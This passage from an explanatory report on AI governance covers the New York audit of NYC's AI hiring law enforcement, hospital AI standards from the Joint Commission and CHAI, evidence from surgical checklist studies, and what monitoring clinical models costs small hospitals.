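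The New York State Comptroller reviewed how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025 and called enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. A low number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers obeyed the law.

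The agency had also examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, over matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. Both reviews covered only companies already known to have published an audit, so neither could detect companies that had failed to publish a required audit. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to study why complaints were so rare. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits, so it gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

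The two reviews of the same 32 companies suggest that the number of completed audits is an unreliable measure of safety. An organisation should occasionally have someone else repeat a check from the original records, because a superficial check and a thorough one can both end with "no problems found".

### Health care's new checklists

US hospitals now have three connected sets of standards. The Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, published guidance with CHAI in September 2025. CHAI released its playbooks in May 2026, and the Joint Commission launched its certification in June. The headings below come from Palmieri and colleagues and from Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

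| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Guidance | Policies and governance; privacy and transparency; data security; quality monitoring; reporting of safety events; risk and bias assessment; education and training |
| Playbooks | AI policy; organisational structure; resources; management over the AI's lifecycle; risk and impact assessment; data management; third parties; education, training and feedback |
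| Certification | Governance; data management; risk and bias reduction; monitoring, evaluation and validation; transparency, education and training |

Much of the guidance matches the controls in earlier sections. Under the guidance, hospitals should test tools on local data, obtain the vendor's validation and bias results, and monitor a tool more often the closer it is to patient care. They should also tell the governing board about AI activities and adverse events, and report safety events confidentially to independent bodies.

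The guidance is voluntary, and the Joint Commission has not made it part of the accreditation that hospitals need before they can bill insurers. But Palmieri and colleagues expect courts to consider the guidance when deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care. A hospital that can't afford to follow it could then face more liability, although courts may take the hospital's resources into account.

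The certification assesses the organisation and doesn't validate any individual tool. A certified hospital could still run a sepsis model that performs badly on its patients. The certificate means the hospital has shown it has a process for detecting poor performance, so patients and insurers should not treat it as an assessment of the model.

The Joint Commission also lets each hospital decide which AI tools to put through governance. Its executives told Healthcare Dive that certified organisations need some kind of register of their AI products and should track changes to them. One executive said he would leave out a laundry's washing machine with AI in it, but a hospital could also leave out a scheduling tool that affects how long sick patients wait. New York's employers have similar freedom to decide what the law covers. However, a certifier can ask to see a hospital's register and question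 what is missing from it, which a job seeker can't do with an employer.

### Do checklists reduce harm?

The closest thing to a survey of the evidence on clinical AI is the review by El Arab and colleagues, who searched four databases up to February 2026. They found no settled standards in the literature for when a hospital should act on a monitoring result or what it should do, and little evidence from systems in routine use. They were not looking specifically for trials of governance checklists, so their review can't rule out that one exists.

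Surgeons have tested their checklists much more thoroughly. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a 19-item list at eight hospitals in eight countries (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). Staff went through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. The death rate fell from 1.5% among the 3,733 patients studied before the change to 0.8% among the 3,955 studied after it, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

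*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) found a much smaller fall in deaths. It compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The checklist may still have helped, since the data are compatible with a fall in deaths of up to a fifth, but a fall of nearly half, as in the eight hospitals, is very unlikely in Ontario.

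One explanation is that many Ontario hospitals adopted the checklist mainly on paper. They reported using it in nearly all operations, but a completed form doesn't prove that staff stopped to listen. In the eight-hospital study, local teams introduced the checklist with training, and the share of patients who received all six safety measures tracked by the researchers rose from 34% to 57%.

There are other explanations. Ontario's patients were less likely to die in the first place, and its hospitals may already have been doing most of what was on the list. The eight-hospital study had no control group, so staff may have taken more care because someone was watching, or deaths may have fallen partly for unrelated reasons. We can't tell from the two studies how much each explanation contributed. In any case, it is sensible for a deployer to measure whether the work changed as well as whether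 staff completed the form. The invented hospital could count the alarms that led to a recorded decision and time each repair.

Governance checklists differ from surgical ones in ways that suggest they are even easier to adopt only on paper. A surgical team completes its checklist in a few minutes with the patient present, and an item such as giving antibiotics before the incision directly prevents infection. Model governance takes months and involves people who may never meet, and an item such as "the hospital has an AI policy" protects patients only if several other people then act on it.

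However, one governance check can protect far more people than one surgical check. If an auditor finds the wrong threshold in a live sepsis model, fixing it improves every later alert, whereas a surgical team that notices a missing antibiotic helps one patient. The benefit would be hard to see in a hospital's death rate because such faults are rare and most deaths are unrelated to the model.

A trial could use a more sensitive measure, such as how long staff take to find and repair faults. Researchers could introduce the checklist at hospitals in random order and plant harmless faults in a test copy of each hospital's system. The trial would show whether the checklist helps staff find and repair faults faster, but not how much harm the faster repairs prevent.

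### What the checks cost a small hospital

The checks described in earlier sections take substantial time and money. For its sepsis alert alone, the invented hospital would spend about 118 hours a month, roughly three-quarters of a full-time job: 33 on reviewing disagreements, 33 on examining patients before seeing a score, and 52 on reading 310 records of unflagged patients at ten minutes each. Four controls audits at $20,000 each and one full audit at $100,000 would add $180,000 a year. Real prices will differ, but few hospitals have only one model to check.

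IHI's *AI Monitoring*, which reports the experience of a group of US health care organisations, says that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money to monitor AI comprehensively. It adds that there are no ready-made tools yet for continuous tracking by patient group, and that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. IHI therefore suggests that organisations at least decide how often to monitor, which figures to report, and which results should prompt them to reconsider keeping the tool.

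The checks cost small hospitals more per patient, because much of the cost doesn't depend on the number of patients. Checking an access log or a live threshold takes about as long in a hospital with 1,000 emergency patients a month as in one with 10,000. The invented hospital's audits cost $1.50 per patient, and the same audits would cost the smaller hospital $15. With only 50 sepsis cases a month, the smaller hospital would also be able to detect only a large fall in sensitivity.

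About half of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. In 2024, 59% of these small hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 96% of the largest. ONC found that small and independent hospitals were less likely to test their models locally. Among all hospitals using predictive AI, 80% had models from the company that supplies their record system. Palmieri and colleagues expect smaller hospitals to buy ready-made products and trust the vendor's assurances, which would leave the vendor as the main evaluator of its own products.

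One remedy is shared monitoring. Palmieri and colleagues point out that hospitals rely on state licensing rather than assessing every doctor's competence from scratch, but no equivalent agency exists for AI. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms. The Biden administration favoured that approach, and the Trump administration opposes it. Critics fear that CHAI, with its strong industry membership, would protect the dominant vendors and act as an unofficial regulator.

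A service that hospitals own jointly, or that a university runs for them, might avoid some of that conflict of interest. Ten small hospitals that pooled their results would notice a fault in the model itself much sooner, and they could share one full audit. If each paid $10,000 towards the shared audit and $80,000 for its own controls audits, its yearly bill would halve to $90,000.

A shared service would cut the bill by less than nine-tenths, because each hospital would still have to do some of the work itself. The service can calculate the metrics, test new versions and warn all ten hospitals about a fault found at one of them. But someone on site has to notice if blood results stop arriving or a bed manager starts using the scores. Each hospital also needs its own decision owner, because an outside analyst can't reassign its nurses.
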